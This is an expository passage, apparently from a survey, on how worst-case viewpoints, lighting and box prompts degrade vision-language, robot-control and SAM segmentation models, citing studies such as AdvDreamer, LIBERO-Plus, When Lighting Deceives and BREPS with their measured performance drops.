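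Searches for the worst pose produce much larger drops. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, start from a single photograph, so they need no ready-made model of the object. Their method, AdvDreamer, works in four steps:

1. Cut out the object and fill in the background behind it.
2. Reconstruct the object in three dimensions from the one picture.
3. Change its pose with six parameters: three rotations, two shifts and the scale.
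4. Blend the object back into the background.

AdvDreamer then looks for a bell-shaped distribution of the six parameters that makes a model fail. Unlike ViewFool's, this distribution includes correlations between the parameters, so it can follow a slanted failure region, but describing it takes 27 numbers instead of 12. The widely used vision-language models OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 lost 65% to 80% of their performance on the resulting pictures. GPT-4o lost nearly 50% when describing pictures or answering questions about them.

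As with ViewFool, these are not failure rates for ordinary pictures. AdvDreamer addresses one weakness of Hamdi and Ghanem's maps. The paper notes that synthetic objects often have textures unlike those in photographs, so a model may fail because of the texture instead of the pose. AdvDreamer's search therefore avoids poses that score badly on a separate network, which was trained on 120,000 scored pictures to recognise unnatural results. This reduces the problem, although reconstructing an object from one photograph still means inventing its hidden side.

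In 2024, the vision-language model Gemini was already robust to pose in Ollikka's test, but recognising an object is easier than reasoning about it from a new angle. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked models to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most models, especially the small and medium-sized ones, did substantially worse when the picture and the demonstration came from different viewpoints. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step helped only modestly when the viewpoints differed, and often hurt when they were the same. Stronger general models have appeared since, so these results may understate what the best systems can do.

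*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested robot-control models by changing seven aspects of simulated tasks. Changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced performance the most. Models that also received images from a camera on the robot's wrist performed better, probably because moving the outside camera doesn't change the wrist camera's view.

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) comes close to a one-parameter semantic map for robots. It tested robots with the front camera at positions from −90° to 90° around the base, in steps of 5°, with 50 trials per task and viewpoint. On viewpoints absent from training, the control model π0 succeeded in 18.3% of trials at sliding a block and 29.8% at switching off a lamp. CamVLA, a method designed for changing viewpoints, raised these rates to 44.5% and 58.0%. For another control model, GR00T N1.7, it raised the average from 28.4% to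 38.4%. Even with CamVLA, the robots failed in 42% to 62% of trials. Such a map is noisier than a map of a classifier. At a true success rate of 40%, 50 trials have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a dip at one camera position may be chance.

### Lighting

Worst-case lighting can reduce accuracy as much as worst-case viewpoints. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) changed the lighting in photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and tested CLIP-type models on them. Accuracy fell by 51% for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, 34% for Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 and 14% for EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. The study suggests that larger models may be slightly more robust.

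Size may not be the cause, because the models also differ in their training data and in how well they extract visual features, as *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) notes after testing the same three models and one more. In the earlier study's question-answering tests, the larger InstructBLIP fell by 24%, almost as much as the smaller OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2, which fell by up to 26% and 25%. As with AdvDreamer, the test conditions were chosen to cause errors, so these drops don't show how wide a range of ordinary lighting is safe.

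### A map of prompt boxes

The most detailed recent map covers a different kind of input, the box a user draws around an object in promptable segmentation to get the object's outline from a network. *BREPS* (Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how the outline changes when the box moves. These boxes are inputs to the network, like a camera angle, and do not describe robust regions. Each box has four coordinates, so the space of possible boxes has four dimensions. An axis-aligned robust region in that space would be a range for each coordinate, and every point in it would be a different user-drawn box.

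For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, testing every combination of the box's four coordinates would take about 10¹² runs. Moskalenko and colleagues therefore kept the box centred on the object and varied only its height and width, which still took about a million runs per object. They scored each predicted outline by intersection over union (IoU), which is 100% for a perfect outline. IoU is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

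The resulting maps look much like those of Hamdi and Ghanem, with plateaus of high quality that end abruptly and contain holes where quality is far lower. Changing the box by one pixel can cause a large drop in quality. The evidence is stronger than for the teapot or the chair, because the pictures are real and no renderer comes between the parameters and the network. The maps also leave no gaps between samples for centred boxes with whole-pixel sides, unlike a 3° grid of views.

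Moskalenko and colleagues asked 2,500 people, half of them on phones, to draw ten boxes each to find out which boxes people draw, collecting 50 boxes for each of 500 pictures. Different users' boxes for the same object often led to outlines of very different quality, with a typical spread of about 15 percentage points. How closely a box fitted the object was only weakly related to the quality of the outline, so users can't reliably avoid the holes by drawing more carefully.

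Moskalenko and colleagues then used gradient descent to search for the best and worst plausible boxes, penalizing boxes that differ from the ideal one by an unusual amount. The penalty reduces each box's deviation to a single number, so a box could still be unusual in a way the number doesn't capture. The table gives the average IoU on 800 COCO pictures for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Box that fits exactly | Worst box found | Best box found |
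|---|---|---|---|
| SAM ViT-H | 87.5% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| SAM-HQ ViT-H | 87.7% | 76.7% | 89.5% |
| SAM 2.1 Hiera-S | 87.1% | 52.6% | 89.6% |
| SAM 2.1 Hiera-L | 87.8% | 59.8% | 90.1% |
| RobustSAM ViT-H | 34.2% | 23.4% | 37.5% |

The first four models are within a percentage point of one another when the box fits exactly, but differ by up to 24 points with the worst box. This supports Hamdi and Ghanem's claim that standard accuracy and robustness must be measured separately, using more models and avoiding their selection problem. Moskalenko and colleagues use the gap between the best and worst box as their robustness score, but a small gap isn't always good. RobustSAM ViT-H's gap is only 14 points, about the same as SAM ViT-H's, because RobustSAM's outlines are poor even with the best box.
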